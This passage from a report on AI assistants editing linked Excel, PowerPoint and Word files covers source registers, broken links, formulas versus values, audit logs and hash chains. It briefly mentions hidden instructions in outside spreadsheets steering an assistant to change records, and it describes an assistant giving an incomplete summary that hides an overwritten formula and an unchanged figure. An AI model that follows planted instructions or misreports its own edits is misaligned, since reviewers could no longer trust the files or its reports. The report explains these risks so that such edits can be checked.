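*Proof-Carrying Numbers* (PCN), a protocol from 2025, addresses that gap by checking each number before the reader sees it. The model can write a number with a reference to an entry in a trusted dataset. Software compares the two, then marks the number as verified if they agree and flags it if they don't. A number without a reference stays unmarked. In the sales report, "42%" with a reference to North's share would be flagged once the trusted data contained 44.8%. Without a reference, it would appear unmarked among verified figures, so a reviewer would know where to look first.

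None of these methods guarantees that the model chose the right reference. A formula can point to the wrong row, as LSTM2 did. A sentence about North could contain 33.1% with a valid reference to South's share, and a check that only compares the number with the entry would pass it. But a reviewer can find such mistakes by reading the reference next to the sentence, without guessing what the model did.

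Words are harder to link than numbers. Piscitelli and colleagues expect phrases such as "significantly higher" to cause trouble because people disagree about what they mean. A company can solve this in its own reports by defining such phrases. If it defines "strong growth" as at least 20%, a formula can select the phrase, and correcting West would remove "strong" along with the 25%.

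## Preparing the files before an assistant edits them

An assistant can follow a reference from a sentence to a cell only if someone has recorded it, and in most office files nobody has. Preparing the files means adding the missing references, then deciding which number is right and what the assistant may change.

### Freeze a copy of every file

Users should copy the workbook, the deck, the report and the relevant ledger page into a folder that nobody will edit. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* advises starting a wide-ranging edit with a trusted copy of the workbook. It also warns that spreadsheets from outside can contain hidden instructions that lead the assistant to change records, so users should check where each file came from.

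Copying the files without opening them preserves their numbers, because opening a workbook can change them. According to Microsoft's *External links may be calculated when you open a workbook*, Excel fully recalculates any workbook last saved in an earlier version of Excel. For figures from other workbooks, it uses a hidden table of stored values, even if the user declines to update the links, and the results may differ from the previous ones.

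A copied deck can also change. Linked objects in Word and PowerPoint store the complete path to their source file, as Korchok (2021) explains in *Updating links between MS Excel to word and ppt*, so the copy still points to the live workbook. If someone opens it after the correction and accepts an update, the "old" chart will show the new numbers. It helps to keep PDFs of the deck and the report as well, since PDFs have no links to refresh.

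### Choose a source of record for each figure

The source for West is easy to choose because the company already treats the ledger as correct. The total and the growth rate come from formulas, so the source of each is a workbook cell. Last year's 8.00 is harder because it may come from last year's signed report, and if someone has revised the ledger since then, a person has to choose between the two figures. The best source is usually the place where somebody is responsible for correcting the number, even if another copy is easier to reach.

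Wu and Wu point out that every location can repeat the same wrong value, so the sales files' agreement on 2.70 doesn't show that it is correct. An assistant may also choose a poor source if nobody names one. In the Microsoft test that Chauhan describes, the chat-based model took numbers from headline summaries instead of the reported accounts and confused the company's forecasts with its actual results.

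### List the dependent figures

The person preparing the files can start in the workbook, where Excel's Trace Dependents command draws arrows from B4 to the cells that use it. They can then search the deck and the report for the old values of those cells, in every form a writer might have used, such as "10.0", "$10 million", "25%" and "a quarter". A search for "42%" finds the sentence about North.

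Someone also has to read the text for conclusions that contain no number. If the report said "Growth beat the target" and the target was 20%, the correction would make that sentence false.

Microsoft's *Manage workbook links* says Excel has no automatic way to find every link to the other workbooks that feed a file's figures. It lists formulas, defined names, text boxes, chart titles and chart data as places to look. The accountants' institute ICAEW adds to that list the rules that restrict what people can enter in a cell.

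### The register of figures

A register records each figure once, with its source and every place it appears. For the sales files before the correction, it would look like this:

| Identifier | Source | Unit | Period | Decimals | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALES-N | Ledger, typed in B2 | $ million | This quarter | 2 | B2; deck, North's bar |
| SALES-S | Ledger, typed in B3 | $ million | This quarter | 2 | B3; deck, South's bar |
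| SALES-W | Ledger, typed in B4 | $ million | This quarter | 2 | B4; deck, West's bar |
| SALES-LY | Last year's report, typed in B6 | $ million | Same quarter last year | 2 | B6 |
| TOTAL | B5 =SUM(B2:B4) | $ million | This quarter | 2 | B5; report |
| GROWTH | B7 =B5/B6-1 | % | This quarter against last year's | 1 | B7; deck headline; report |
| SHARE-N | C2 =B2/B5 | % of total | This quarter | 1 | C2; report |
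| SHARE-S | C3 =B3/B5 | % of total | This quarter | 1 | C3 |
| SHARE-W | C4 =B4/B5 | % of total | This quarter | 1 | C4 |

West is in B4, so searching the source column for B4 finds the rows that use it directly, which are TOTAL (inside the range B2:B4) and SHARE-W. TOTAL is in B5, and searching for B5 finds GROWTH and all three shares. The row for SHARE-N lists the report, so the sentence about North also needs to change. Together with West's bar in the deck, these rows give all ten dependent figures.

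Filling in the other columns raises questions that are easy to overlook. The workbook's label "Last year" doesn't make clear whether 8.00 covers a quarter or a whole year, and the growth rate makes sense only if it's a quarter. Rounding matters too. The old report gave the total as "$10.0 million", with one decimal place. Under the same rule the new total would be $9.4 million, and a reader who compared that with 8.0 would get growth of 17.5% instead of 17.1%. Two decimal places avoid the mismatch. (For percentages, the rule here drops a final zero, so 25.0% appears as 25%.)

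For a workbook with thousands of formulas, it's enough for the register to list the figures that appear in other files and the inputs behind them. Registering every cell would be impractical, and it's unnecessary because the formulas already link the cells inside the workbook.

### What must change, what may change and what is protected

OfficeEditBench's tasks distinguish between changes that are required, changes that are permitted but not required, and content that is protected. In the sales example, the West cell and its ten dependent figures must change. The scale of the chart's axis and the line breaks in the headline may change if the new numbers make that necessary. Everything else is protected, including things a reader can't see, such as formulas, hidden sheets, links and the stored chart data for North and South.

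A phrase such as "a very good year" doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The report's author should decide whether 17.1% is still very good, so the assistant should point out the phrase without changing it.

Excel can block typing in protected cells, but a program that edits the file directly can still change them. Locking cells helps catch accidents, but it doesn't replace the frozen copy.

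### Four ways to connect the files

| Connection | How it updates | How it breaks | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed value | Someone retypes it | Its source changes | Only the number |
| Pasted value with a source note | Someone checks the source and pastes again | Its source changes, or the cell in the note moves | The number, its source and the date of the copy |
| Linked Office object | On opening or on request, depending on the settings | Someone moves the file, renames the sheet or turns off updates | The number, and the source path if the link survives |
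| Document generated from data | Someone runs the program again | The program reads the wrong cell, or a new run erases edits made by hand | A template with a reference for each figure |

Linked objects need the most care because they can fail without any visible change. Microsoft's *Linked objects and embedded objects* explains that a Word file with a linked object stores only the source's location and displays a representation of the data. An embedded object is a static copy inside the document, but the two can look the same on the page.

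Moving the files is the most common danger. Microsoft (2012) described a case in which a user moved a Word document and its linked workbook to another folder. Word sometimes didn't offer to update the table, and it no longer recognised the table as linked. PowerPoint shows an error message about a broken link when someone tries to edit the chart's data, according to Microsoft's *Update or remove a broken link to an external file*. A presenter who never edits the data could show an outdated chart for months. If someone renames a sheet, Excel's list of links can show "Worksheet not found", but only readers who open the list will see it.

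The owner of a workbook can also set Excel not to update links or ask about updating them, and Microsoft warns that other users then won't know the data is out of date. Excel's Break Links command replaces every linked formula with its current value and can't be undone. Removing a link in Word usually causes no visible change, according to Office Watch.

Starting a new quarter with a new workbook may also change what Word links to. In *Changing linked Excel worksheet object item source in Word* (2024), one user reported that after they pointed a linked cell to a second, identical template, Word linked to the whole worksheet instead of the same cell.

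### Stored copies that go out of date

A chart on a slide can store its data in both the small embedded workbook and a cache, which Microsoft's *NumberingCache Class* defines as the last data shown on the chart. A program has to update both, as White does in *Update Cached Data and Embedded XLSX for Charts in DOCX, PPTX*. If an assistant's code changes only the workbook, West's bar stays at 2.70. If it changes only the cache, the bar looks right until someone edits the chart's data and PowerPoint redraws the bar from the old workbook.

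Excel files have a similar problem. When openpyxl, a Python library for editing workbooks, reads results instead of formulas, it gets the values stored when Excel last read the sheet, according to openpyxl's *Simple usage*. It doesn't recalculate them. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, a user changed two cells with openpyxl, saved the workbook under a new name and found that another program read its formulas as empty. An assistant that corrects B4 this way has to recalculate the workbook before it looks up the growth rate for the headline, or it may find nothing there.

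A program can safely open a workbook to read only the results of its formulas, as long as it doesn't save the file. Clark (2015), in *How to save in openpyxl without losing formulae?*, confirmed that a program can't open a workbook this way and keep its formulas. A single save can therefore replace every formula in the workbook with a typed value.

Files still need links even when an assistant can update them together. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* says that when a user adjusts an assumption in Excel, the PowerPoint chart and the number in a Word memo will update too. Claude does this by editing files that the user keeps open side by side. Unless it also inserts a link, the number in the memo is still a typed value after the session ends.

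Pasted values with source notes are probably the best choice for the three figures in the sales report. They go out of date, but nobody expects them to update, and they stay intact when the report is emailed. A link suits the chart if the files stay in one shared folder. Generating the documents is worth the setup when the same report comes out every month.

### Formulas or values

Chauhan's argument that formulas make an AI's work easier to check also applies to correcting it. Someone who disagrees with an assumption can change it in its cell instead of asking the AI for a new analysis, and the workbook still works months later without the AI.

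Assistants don't reliably use formulas by themselves. Yen and colleagues found that the Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Excel, as well as ChatGPT Pro, tended to enter values where formulas belonged, though the values were usually correct.

A formula can still be wrong, or too complicated to check. Yen and colleagues give an example in which one long formula calculates a company's total expenses, including debt, interest and a penalty fee. The result is correct, but a manager with little time can't tell. In another example, a formula adds up the sales of Alice, Bob and Charlie in rows 5 to 7. When someone adds Diana in row 8, the total leaves out her $6,700. The total still looks as if it updates automatically, which may make people trust it more than a typed number.

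Even so, formulas are better for calculated figures. A reviewer can find Diana's missing sales by reading the formula, but would have to add everything up again to check a typed total. The assistant should put one step in each cell and keep rates and other assumptions in their own labelled cells. An Excel table would have prevented the Diana error, because a reference to a table column extends when someone adds a row.

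Typed values still belong in inputs and in copies that must stay as they were when signed. The spreadsheet instructions for AI agents in Agentpedia's *xlsx* (2026) require a note giving the source and date of each typed input. The agent instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) would allow a signed copy to hold typed values, since they require formulas when the workbook should update but accept values if the user explicitly asks for them.

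### Ordinary operations that break formulas

A correct formula can become wrong when someone rearranges the sheet. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, tested how often people notice. They gave 25 people four tasks based on real spreadsheets, such as updating a gradebook. Twelve used Google Sheets and 13 used Kale, a prototype whose formulas can refer only to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column. Kale also gives each row a hidden ID, so a reference to that row can follow it when it moves.

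The participants wrote formulas, then added, sorted or moved data. The table shows how many had an error caused by that operation. It excludes people whose other mistakes kept them from encountering the problem.

| Operation | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rows at the edges of a list of classes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a project column beside the averaged ones | 10 of 12 (83%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
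| Adding students to the gradebook | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting rows used in an average | 5 of 9 (56%) | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting rows that contain named cells | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 13 |
| Moving the first and last rows of a range | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Copying a formula down a column | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Kale didn't help with the project column. The formula averaged only part of each row, so a reference to the whole row wasn't suitable, and most people in both groups failed to add the new project. Kale also caused two errors. Two participants who had to swap the pay rates for two jobs did it by exchanging the job titles and moving the rows. The references followed the rows, so the average kept using the old pay rates.

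The six nonzero rates in Google Sheets are about eight to 21 times Panko's 3.9% of cells, though Coblenz and colleagues describe the rates as orders of magnitude higher. The comparison is loose because the researchers designed the tasks to cause these errors. The study shows that people often miss the damage, but not how often it happens in normal work. The groups were small, and the difference in the total number of correct formulas wasn't statistically significant. Excel users might do better in one respect, since Excel displays a warning when someone adds data next to a range.

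The results for sorting matter most for the register because it identifies figures by their cells. If someone sorts the three regions from smallest to largest, West moves to row 2, and a reference from the report to C2 points to West's share instead of North's. Naming the cell doesn't solve this, because names in Excel and Google Sheets stay where they are when the rows move. None of the seven people who encountered that problem in Google Sheets fixed it. An assistant should therefore not sort, insert or move rows during a correction, and anyone who does so later has to update the register.

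### An instruction for the sales correction

With the register finished, the instruction can be short:

> Correct West's sales for this quarter from 2.70 to 2.07 ($ million). The source is the sales ledger. If the ledger shows a different figure, stop and ask. In the workbook, enter 2.07 in B4 and recalculate, but do not type in B5, B7 or C2 to C4. In the deck, update West's bar, including the data stored with the chart, and take the growth rate in the headline from B7. In the report, take the growth rate from B7, the total from B5 and North's share from C2. You may also change the scale of the chart's axis and the line breaks in the headline. Do not change anything else, including the ledger, other typed values, formulas, links, hidden sheets and formatting, and do not sort, insert or move rows. Round dollar amounts in millions to two decimal places and percentages to one. If another number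 or statement seems to depend on West's sales, list it and leave it as it is.

The instruction deliberately leaves out the expected results (9.37, 17.1% and 44.8%) because an assistant that has them can type them in without using the formulas, and the reviewer then loses an independent check. The reviewer should calculate them beforehand and keep them separately.

Users can put rules that apply to every edit, such as never typing over a formula, in the assistant's saved instructions. In Claude's add-ins, the instructions for Excel apply only to Excel, so users have to enter them again for Word and PowerPoint. Copilot in Excel can load such rules from a file in the user's OneDrive, according to Microsoft's *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks*. The source and scope of a particular correction belong in the request, because they change each time.

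## Recording each AI edit so that someone else can follow it

The instruction for the sales correction describes what the assistant should do but doesn't record the edits it made. Six months later, someone may question the 17.1% on the slide after the analyst who wrote the instruction has left the company. Anyone checking the figure then will need an audit trail, a time-ordered record of edits that lets an outsider work out who changed what, and from which source.

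### What a reviewer will want to know

Companies often log whatever the software makes easy to log, and end up with a long file that nobody can use. Starting from the reviewer's questions gives a shorter list:

- What did the cell or sentence contain before the edit, and what did it contain afterwards?
- Where did the new content come from, and has that source changed since?
- Who asked for the change, and in what words?
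- Which model and which editing software made it?
- Has anyone checked it, and against what?

The wording of the request matters because it determines what counts as over-editing. Rewriting "a very good year" might be helpful or a fault depending on the request, and a reader can't tell which from the files alone.

Recording the model and software versions helps when someone discovers a fault later. Suppose the company learns in January that one release of its editing tool sometimes replaced formulas with typed values. If every record includes the release number, someone can list the affected edits in minutes. Otherwise, they have to check every workbook the assistant edited the previous autumn.

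### Two records from the sales correction

Here are invented but complete records for the West cell and for the deck's headline, assuming the assistant followed the instruction correctly.

| Field | West's sales | Growth in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 118 | 120 |
| File and location | Sales workbook, B4 (SALES-W) | Deck, slide 2, title (GROWTH) |
| Old content | 2.70, typed number | "up 25%", plain text |
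| New content | 2.07, typed number | "up 17.1%", plain text |
| Source | Sales ledger, West, this quarter: 2.07 | Workbook, B7: =B5/B6-1, giving 0.17125 |
| Source version | Frozen copy of December 1 | Workbook version 15, saved after record 118 |
| Basis for the source | The software logged the assistant reading this ledger row, and the values match | The software copied the value from B7 |
| Operation | Replace the number | Round to one decimal place, replace the text |
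| Request | Request 31, stored in full | Request 31 |
| Model and tool | Model 5.2, editing tool 3.1 | Model 5.2, editing tool 3.1 |
| Responsible person | The analyst who made the request | The same analyst |
| Time | December 3, 14:02 UTC | December 3, 14:05 UTC |
| Approval | Finance manager, 15:10, compared with the ledger | None yet |

Record 119, not shown, covers West's bar in the chart. A reviewer who doubts the headline can go from record 120 to cell B7 in version 15 of the workbook, follow the formulas to B4, and find in record 118 that B4 came from the ledger. W3C's PROV standard could express the same links as a graph, but a plain table is enough for most offices.

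The old and new content need to include formulas as well as values. A log with only values would show the total changing from 10.00 to 9.37, as the reviewer expects, but would not show that the faulty edit removed the SUM formula.

The type of content in a cell matters too. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a program that British customs officials wrote to audit the spreadsheets in tax submissions. Among other tricks, it looked for numbers entered as text, which Excel counts as zero when summing a column. If an assistant wrote West's 2.07 as text, the cell could look right while the total fell to 7.30.

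A source listed as "Sales ledger" also needs a version. If someone revises West's figure to 2.09 in January, the workbook and the ledger will disagree, and a reviewer will need the frozen copy to tell whether the assistant misread the ledger or the ledger changed afterwards.

The approval field should record what the approver compared, because someone who clicks "approve" on a card may have only read the card. If the user turned on automatic acceptance, the field should record that nobody looked at the edit.

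Even a complete set of such records would miss figures that change without being edited and figures that should have been edited but weren't. Changing B4, for example, also changes five calculated figures in the workbook. The software can capture these changes by saving the value of every figure in the register before and after each request. It can also catch under-editing, because the register already lists every place where a dependent figure appears. At the end of each job, the software can list the places that should have changed but didn't. After the faulty edit, that list would contain only the "42%" in the report.

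Some products already store part of this record. OfficePlane, a system in which AI agents write and edit documents, keeps separate records for sources and revisions, according to its *Source Trail*. A revision record includes the operation, the content before and after, the previous revision and the time. A source record links a section of the new document to a section of an older one, and names the model. This is a good start, but linking whole sections is too coarse for the sales report, where a single sentence takes its three figures from three cells. The listed fields also omit the source's version, the responsible person and any approval. In the sample record, the edited paragraph ends with the word "reviewed", but no field identifies a reviewer.

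### What Excel records

Excel's Changes pane shows who changed a cell, where, when, and what the previous value was. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* gives the pane's limit as the past 365 days, but older guides still give 60 days, as an earlier version of that page did. The workbook has to be in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage, according to MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024).

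MrExcel also notes that when someone types a new value and other cells recalculate, Excel logs only the typed change. After the correct edit, the pane would list only B4, so a reviewer looking for when growth fell from 25% to 17.1% would find no entry for B7.

The pane shows changes to cell values and formulas, including moved, sorted, inserted and deleted cells. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* lists changes the pane leaves out, including edits to charts and other objects, PivotTable operations (a PivotTable is Excel's tool for summarising data), formatting, filtering and hiding cells. When Codex makes a hidden sheet visible, the pane might not show that either.

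That page also warns that previous values can be missing when someone edits through code or an add-in. This matters more when an assistant does the editing, because the Claude and ChatGPT tools for Excel are add-ins. The pane could show 9.37 in B5 without showing that a formula used to be there. Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens, so it's worth testing on a scrap workbook before relying on the pane.

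Uploading or replacing the file can also empty the pane. An assistant that edits a copy of the workbook in Python and uploads it over the original may therefore erase the record of colleagues' earlier changes, along with any record of its own. Editing in an old version of Excel clears the pane too. Excel for the web also has a command that permanently clears it for every user of the workbook.

Version history survives the reset. It stores earlier copies of the file that users can open or restore, and Microsoft recommends it for looking further back. How far back it goes depends on the organisation's storage limits, which somebody should check before a dispute arises. Copilot can now work with automatic saving turned off, so a single saved version may combine many edits.

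### Telling Copilot's edits from a person's

Until this year, a reviewer could not easily tell Copilot's edits in the pane from those of the person using Copilot. In May 2026, Excel for the web began marking Copilot's changes with an icon, according to Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Microsoft's monthly announcements. In November, Excel for Windows began grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards for users who test early versions. Grouping makes a long job easier to skim, but a reviewer should open each card, since one overwritten formula is easy to miss in a summary of 30 edits.

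Microsoft describes the icon as a label for Copilot. Edits by another company's add-in probably appear under the name of whoever was using it, in which case the pane would show the assistant's work as the analyst's.

Excel also highlights Copilot's changes and puts a green mark on the tabs of the sheets it changed. These marks help someone watching Copilot work, but according to Releasebot they disappear when Copilot finishes its turn, so a reviewer who opens the file later won't see them.

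The request is stored separately, in Copilot's chat history, which the user can delete, as Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* explains. Users can't delete a single conversation, so anyone who wants to remove one has to delete the whole history, including the request to correct West. The company should save the text of each request with the edits it led to.

Since August, users have been able to ask Copilot how a workbook has changed and which changes AI made. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Excel Copilot Canvas feature* (2026) compares this feature to revisions in Word. Asking Copilot saves time but adds no evidence, because according to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*, it reports only what is in the workbook's change history. Any change missing from that history will also be missing from the answer.

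### What Word and PowerPoint record

Word's Track Changes marks inserted and deleted text with a name and a time. Unlike the record in Excel's pane, these marks have no fixed expiry date and stay until somebody accepts or rejects them. Accepting a change turns the new words into ordinary text. People usually accept or reject all the changes just before sending a report, which erases the record, so anyone who needs it should first save a copy with the marks still in place.

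Copilot can work with tracked changes down to single words and shows them by default, according to a Microsoft notice (2026) about Word for Windows and Mac. The sample requests in the notice include an instruction to turn on Track Changes, and it would be sensible to include it in every request. It isn't clear from the notice whether a tracked change carries Copilot's name or the user's. A company can check by asking Copilot to change one word and looking at the mark.

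In the report, tracked changes would show "25%" becoming "17.1%" and "$10.0 million" becoming "$9.37 million", but not which cells the new numbers came from. PowerPoint has traditionally had no equivalent of Track Changes, so people rely on saved versions of the deck. Even with every Office feature switched on, the history of the sales correction is split across three places, none of which records the links between the files.

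### Four levels of recording

A company has to decide how much detail to record, and more detail isn't always more useful.

| Level | What it captures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File versions | The whole file at each save | Storage, and time spent comparing versions | The source, the request, and the order of edits between saves |
| Cell or passage changes | Old and new content in one place | Little in Excel and Word, more if the company needs one log for all files | Recalculated figures and, in Excel, charts and formatting |
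| Tool calls | Each file the assistant read and each command it issued, with the result | Special software, large logs, and copies of private data | Whether something the assistant read affected what it wrote, and edits made by another route |
| Claims in prose | A sentence, linked to the evidence for it | Someone has to judge each link, and judge it again when the evidence changes | How the sentence came to be written |

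A tool call is a command that the assistant sends to other software, such as "read B7" or "replace this title". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough review of recording at this level. It covers 71 works on AI agents, 24 of them from 2026, and its main point is that a detailed log of events can still omit the relationships a reviewer cares about.

The software can observe that the assistant read B7 and then wrote the headline, and Wang and colleagues call such records instrumented. Just as use doesn't imply derivation in PROV, this record doesn't establish that the headline depends on B7. Someone has to infer the dependence, for example by rerunning the edit with a different number in B7 and checking whether the headline changes to match. If the assistant names B7 as its source, the record is declared, which is the weakest kind.

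Whether the evidence supports the sentence is also a separate question. An old report in the folder might influence the assistant to write "a very good year" without giving any reason to believe it. And the ledger would support "West sold $2.07 million" even if the assistant had never opened it. A person or a model has to judge support by reading both the sentence and the evidence.

Wang and colleagues advise against logging in finer detail, such as recording each word the model generates, because finer logs would still contain neither dependence nor support. They recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a consistent procedure for judging evidence. I think they are right for office files, except that no rerun is needed to establish dependence when software copies a value, as it does from B7 into the headline in record 120. Having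 the software insert figures is also cheaper than working out afterwards where the model got them.

A reasonable combination for the sales files is a saved version before and after each request, a record for each changed cell or passage, and a list of the tool calls. Judging claims one by one is worthwhile for the figures in the register and any conclusion based on them, such as "Growth beat the target", but judging every sentence in a hundred-page report would take days.

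Privacy is a good reason to keep no more than this. A log of tool calls can contain everything the assistant read, such as salaries on a sheet unrelated to the request. It also keeps old values after someone removes them from the file. Companies should therefore store the log apart from the workbook, with its own access rules. Otherwise, they could email it to a customer along with the figures, as other organisations have done with hidden sheets.

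Wang and colleagues built their survey by following citations from 15 works they chose themselves, and nobody outside the team checked their classifications. Seventeen of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed. Coverage is weakest on monitoring running agents, the area closest to this report's topic. These limitations don't undermine the distinction between observed, inferred and declared records.

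### Why the assistant shouldn't write its own log

After the faulty edit, the assistant might report that it had corrected West's sales in all three files and updated the figures that depend on them. That summary would satisfy a busy manager, but it would omit the overwritten formula and wrongly imply that North's share had been updated. The same assistant made both mistakes and wrote the summary, so if it didn't notice that "42%" had to change, it won't report leaving it unchanged.

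Companies learned long ago not to let people supply the evidence for checks on their own work. Panko and Ordway recount the case of John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks. The bank calculated a risk measure for each trader, and back-office staff were supposed to gather the data independently. Rusnak persuaded them to take the data from his own computer, where he had manipulated it. He also talked them out of confirming some trades that didn't exist. Losses had reached $691.2 million by the time a supervisor noticed the missing confirmations. An AI assistant can produce a misleading record by mistake, without a motive like Rusnak's.

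The software that applies the edit is in a better position to write the log, because it handles the actual files:

1. It reads the old content from the file, and doesn't rely on the assistant's command for it.
2. It applies the edit, recalculates the workbook and saves the file.
3. It opens the saved file again and reads the new content, including the formula and the type.
4. It adds a record to a log that the assistant can't edit.
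5. If it can't write the record, it restores the old version of the file.

The third step would catch a change that never reached the saved file, but it would miss one that Word discards when it opens a damaged document, unless the software checks the document in Word itself.

If the assistant can also run its own programs on the files, it can bypass all five steps. The company can either prevent this or compare the files at the end of each job and record any change that has no matching entry.

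### How well models describe spreadsheet edits

A plain-language summary is still useful, because few managers want to read a table of cell addresses. The closest test of how well models write such summaries is *SODBench* (Indika and Molybog, 2025), which asked five models to describe short pieces of code that edit a spreadsheet and measured how closely the wording of each description matched a reference description.

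The three best models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o) averaged between 0.52 and 0.53 on ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1, with no significant difference between them. The weakest, Gemma2 9B, averaged 0.16. Indika and Molybog conclude that language models can write accurate documentation for spreadsheets.

I don't think the scores show that, because ROUGE-L measures shared wording, not accuracy. It is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, even if other words come between them. Suppose the reference is "Change West from 2.70 to 2.07" and each number counts as one word. The false description "Change West from 2.07 to 2.70" matches four of the six words in order and scores 0.67. The correct description "Set B4 to 2.07 instead of 2.70" matches only two and scores 0.31, although an audit trail needs the correct description.

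The reference descriptions are also a problem, because they came from runs in which GPT-4o-mini, and sometimes GPT-4o, carried out the tasks. The benchmark therefore compared some of the models with their own style of writing. It also kept only the 111 of 221 tasks in which the model eventually produced the right spreadsheet, which probably made the edits easier to describe. All five models are now old, and current ones would surely write better descriptions, but SODBench can't supply an error rate for either generation.

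The models in SODBench described code that somebody had already captured, and that order of work is worth copying. Excel's macro recorder can record a user's actions as code. An office can likewise have a model summarise the software's log, with each sentence of the summary pointing to a record number. If the summary gets the direction of a change wrong, the reviewer can look up the record.

### A hash chain, step by step

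Someone with access to the log could change it later, perhaps to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code and always gives the same code for the same text. Each record's code depends on the record's contents and the previous record's code.

A toy version of the chain starts from 0 and drops the decimal point from the new figure in each record, so West's 2.07 becomes 207 and growth of 17.1% becomes 171. Each code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the resulting whole number and dividing by 997.

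| Record | New figure | Code | Code if someone changes record 118 to 2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118, West's cell | 207 | 207 | 270 |
| 119, West's bar | 207 | 642 | 601 |
| 120, headline | 171 | 133 | 856 |

For record 119, for example, 207 × 31 + 207 is 6,624, and dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 642.

If somebody later changes the figure in record 118 to 2.70 but leaves the codes alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the code 270 for that record, while the log has 207. If whoever changed the figure also corrects that code, the code for record 119 will no longer fit, and so on to the end of the log.

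A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every code so that the chain is still consistent. Sending the latest code at the end of each day to somewhere the forger can't reach, such as an auditor's mailbox, makes this detectable. If the auditor has 133 and the log now ends in 856, someone has altered it. The auditor's copy also reveals records deleted from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not.

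The toy function would be useless in practice because it has only 997 possible codes, so a forger could soon find a different figure that gives the same code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers every character of the record and has about 10^77 possible codes. Its designers intended that nobody could find two texts with the same code.

A hash chain doesn't make a record true. If record 118 had named the ledger as the source when the assistant never opened the ledger, every code would still be correct. The chain also wouldn't reveal an edit that never entered the log. To find these errors, someone has to compare the log with the files and the ledger. Storing a hash of each saved file in the record helps, because a reviewer can then confirm that "version 15" is the same file the software saved in December.

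Few agent systems seem to have this protection. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems and found no mention of tamper-evident or signed logs. Developers may have built such features without describing them. Still, a product's "audit log" may be no harder to alter than an ordinary file.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and spreadsheets

For many internal reports, an audit trail is only good practice, but legal duties apply when the figures feed a listed company's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the fraud at Enron, requires executives to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, which are procedures that make errors or fraud less likely to reach the accounts. This duty extends to the spreadsheets behind the accounts.

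Panko and Ordway wrote under the original auditing standard, which regulators replaced in 2007, but the new standard kept its central idea. A control is deficient if it doesn't allow people to prevent or detect misstatements in time. Management can't call its controls effective if they have a serious enough weakness, even if no misstatement has occurred yet. An assistant that edits the accounts unattended, with no record and no later check, would be hard to defend under these rules.

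Panko and Ordway cite the usual rule of thumb that an error of 5% of revenue is material, meaning large enough to influence a reasonable investor. In the sales example, swapping two digits in a single cell made the total 6.7% too high, which would be material if the three regions were the whole company.

A log helps only if somebody reads it. Panko polled just over 800 finance professionals during a Deloitte webcast in 2005. Nearly 88% said their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, but only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Most of the testing they reported was looking the spreadsheet over. The poll is two decades old and its audience wasn't a random sample. Still, reviewers would be repeating the same habit if they quickly clicked to approve each AI edit without checking it closely.

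### The experienced auditor's test

AS 1215, the American standard on audit documentation, requires auditors' working papers to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to find out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when each happened. The standard applies to auditors' own papers and not to every edit in a client's workbook, but the same test is useful for judging whether a record of AI edits is complete.

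An accountant who knows the business but had no part in the correction could try this test on the sales files, using the records, the saved versions and the frozen ledger page. The accountant would try to find out where the 17.1% came from and who approved it. If that requires phoning the analyst, a field is missing from the records. With the two records above, the accountant could trace the number and would also discover that nobody had approved the headline.

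AS 1215 also restricts changes after the file is complete. Auditors may not delete anything, and anything they add must carry the date, the name of the person who added it and the reason. An edit log should work the same way. Someone who finds a mistake in record 118 should add a correcting record and leave the original in place. Auditors have to keep their papers for seven years, far longer than Excel's 365 days, so a company that might need the history for an audit has to export it or keep its own log.

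### Lineage duties for banks

Banks face the most explicit demands for lineage. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published BCBS 239, a set of principles for risk data aimed mainly at the largest international banks. Under these principles, banks should collect risk data mostly automatically, to reduce errors, and reconcile it with their own sources. A bank that relies on manual work and spreadsheets should have consistently applied safeguards, such as a policy on the spreadsheets that staff build themselves.

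The European Central Bank's 2024 guide is more specific and expects the banks it supervises to have complete, up-to-date lineage for their important risk figures, starting where data enters the bank's systems and going down to individual data fields. A list of source files wouldn't be enough. A chain from a ledger row to B4, from B4 to B7 and from B7 to a slide has about the right level of detail, provided that someone updates it whenever the workbook changes. If an assistant replaces the SUM formula in B5 with 9.37, an outdated record will still trace B5 to the cells it used to add up, even though its value no longer depends on them.

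## Working out what changed when nobody watched

A reviewer who relies on an outdated lineage record can miss a lost formula, but can find it by comparing the files before and after the edit. The reviewer needs the request, the edited files and the versions the assistant started from. In OfficeEditBench, Wu and Wu compare each result with the exact file the assistant received, so that changes they made while preparing the file aren't attributed to the assistant.

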